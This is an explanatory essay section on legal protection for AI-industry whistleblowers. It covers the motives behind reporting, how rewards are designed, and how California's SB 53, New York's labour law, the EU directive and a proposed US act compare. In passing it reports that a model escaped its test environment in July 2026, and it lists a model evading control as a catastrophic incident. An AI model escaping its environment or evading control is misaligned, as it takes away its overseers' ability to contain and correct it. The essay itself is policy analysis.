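The SEC figures come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), a study of what drives people to report. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

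At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had partly or wholly moral motives. At least a third also seemed to have a grudge. Financial motives appeared in 27 percent of cases, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; 17 people clearly did, and the record is unclear for another three. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it. This fits the earlier evidence that employees tend to report outside after others have failed to act.

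Beri and Baker also looked for what had held people back. Retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in at least 40 percent of cases. Worry about harming the organisation appeared in only two cases. This may understate how often loyalty silences people, because anyone it silenced completely would never have become a notable whistleblower.

Beri and Baker's sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, including OceanGate's David Lochridge. Cases involving dismissal or death threats are more newsworthy, so ordinary whistleblowers probably suffer less retaliation than these did. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably more common than the 13 percent in the sample. Beri and Baker tried to check flattering accounts of motive against other sources, but people who have become public heroes still have every reason to remember their motives as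 noble. The median organisation had more than 38,000 employees, so the cases are weak evidence about start-ups.

Beri and Baker recommend that an office for AI whistleblowers pay at least as large a share as the SEC does, because people at leading AI companies may be giving up very lucrative careers.

### How a large reward could backfire

*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng's theoretical argument against making rewards too large. In their model, a manager learns of a defect first and chooses whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it to a regulator. When the reward is moderate, managers share what they know, and workers mostly fix defects and occasionally report them. When the reward is very large, workers who learn of a defect are more likely to report it than to fix it. Managers foresee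 this and keep the defect to themselves, so it is neither fixed nor reported.

This simplified example of the turning point uses invented numbers. Suppose an unfixed defect would cost the company $3 million on average, an outside report would cost it $10 million, and a repair would cost almost nothing.

| Chance that an informed worker reports outside | Expected cost to the company of telling her | What the manager does | Share of defects reported |
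|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1 million | Tells her | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | $2 million | Tells her | 20 percent |
| 50 percent | $5 million | Keeps quiet, since silence costs $3 million | None |

A regulator who doubled the reward after seeing reports rise from 10 to 20 percent could therefore find that they stopped altogether.

The argument depends on the manager knowing about the problem first. The battery engineer watched the pack burn, so nobody can hide that fire from her. A founder could still withhold results from other test stands, which she would need to recognise a pattern. Zheng points to Theranos, where Holmes restricted information about the Edison. That example illustrates the harm of secrecy, but nothing suggests that Holmes kept secrets because of whistleblower rewards.

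Rewards can also tempt employees to skip the internal report. In 2024 the Justice Department began a reward programme that pays only for reports of misconduct the department doesn't already know about. Debevoise points out that this encourages employees to go to the department before telling their company. The SEC tries to reduce this problem by treating a tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report, provided the employee goes to the agency within 120 days. That preserves her priority for a reward, but after *Digital Realty* it doesn't protect her job before she goes to the SEC.

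### Danger that breaks no law

"A Right to Warn" objects that ordinary whistleblower laws don't cover dangers that are still legal. In July 2026, a model escaped its test environment. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that this could happen and warned a government body.

Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken, or by making it illegal to ignore the danger, so that anyone who reports it is also reporting a violation. California, New York, the European Union and the US Congress have combined these methods in different ways.

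California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations, but not those who report dangers that break no law. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for AI developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An employee who knows that the founders' public reassurances about this risk are materially false or misleading can therefore report the statements themselves as violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, explains that all employees have this right, not just safety staff.

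Only "covered employees" may report a danger that breaks no rule. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI thinks the definition could cover much of the workforce or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour.

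The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not enough. A cyberattack directed by a person doesn't qualify, whatever its size. A concern about children's safety, like the one the dismissed OpenAI executive raised, probably wouldn't qualify either.

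Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter every month and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who made a report, and that nothing explicitly forbids it from trying.

Covered employees who suffer retaliation have a strong position in court. An employee who is dismissed, for example, needs to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge considering a temporary order against the company must also weigh the chilling effect on other employees, such as the one the battery engineer felt after her colleague was dismissed. Damages from a lawsuit are a more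 serious threat to the company than the fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the bill.

Critics think legislators weakened the bill at the end. According to a California Legislature analysis, the last major amendments came on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits legislators with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. The notice requirement could help, since many AI company insiders did not know about or understand their company's reporting system.

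From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish a yearly summary, without names, of reports from covered employees. These summaries could become the first official evidence of how often AI safety staff use such a law.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 without a whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the section's removal to amendments signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier round.

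New York's employees lose less by this than it seems, because the state's general law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the Labor Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, bars employers from retaliating against someone who reports what she reasonably believes is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not involve a legal violation or 50 victims. The law covers contractors and former employees, and it protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. It also forbids threats to report an employee to the immigration authorities, which matters to engineers on work visas.

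The employee usually has to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The battery engineer could probably call the aviation regulator at once, because the head of engineering has already been told and has refused to act.

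**The European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, and forbids retaliation against their colleagues and relatives. LawAI considers the lack of protection for relatives an important omission in California's law, because both spouses often work in AI there. Under the directive, whistleblowers may go straight to the authorities. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

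The directive protects reports of breaches, not reports of danger alone. But a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who reports that her company has ignored a serious danger will therefore often be reporting a breach. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may exclude some of the dangers that worry AI researchers most. Member states also implement the directive through their own laws, so an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

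Six US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress about a violation of federal law involving AI, or about a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who won their cases would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could take these rights away.

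AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" because they are undefined. Under that wording, if an engineer reports a danger on the day she finds it, the company could argue that she has reported no failure because it has not had time to respond.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft called the Great American AI Act contains its own protections. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues still described all of these as proposals. If Congress doesn't pass the Senate bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

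| | Does it protect a report of danger that breaks no law? | Are contractors covered? | Is going public explicitly protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only catastrophic danger, reported by certain employees | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Not as such, but ignoring a systemic risk may be a breach | Yes | In some circumstances |
| Proposed US act | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | No |

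### Objections to broad protection

A company's test results can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an employee who gives them to an agency loses control over who reads them. Documents about an AI model may also help someone misuse it. American trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to the government, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law isn't clearly covered.

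This objection is strong against protecting leaks to the press but much weaker against protecting confidential reports to an agency. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. The proposed federal act would also make it safer to report that a company's security is poor.

Employees may also be wrong. Two competent engineers can disagree about whether one fire in twelve tests makes a battery dangerous, and the one who loses the argument could claim legal protection whenever her manager criticises her work. Investigations also take time from people who could be fixing real faults. An employer in New York can ask for its legal costs if an employee's lawsuit had no basis, though this may also deter employees with good cases.

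Beri and Baker reply that the harm from false reports depends on how often they succeed, not how many arrive. Suppose following the rules costs a company $2 million, the fine for breaking them is $10 million, and regulators catch half of the companies that break them. If regulators also wrongly fine one in ten honest companies, following the rules saves $4 million in expected fines, which is more than it costs. If they wrongly fine four in ten, it saves only $1 million, so companies do better by breaking the rules.

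The same reasoning supports a broad right to report combined with careful investigation. The standard is also less vague than it sounds. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

### Whether the agency can act

Protection from retaliation doesn't affect p if the agency can't use the report. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through its tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would also need staff who understand the models.

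Limited legal powers are a bigger problem when the danger is lawful. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, that the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change anything, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A researcher could therefore report a dangerous model and keep her job, but the company could still release the model. The battery engineer is better off in this respect, because an aviation regulator can refuse to let the aircraft fly.
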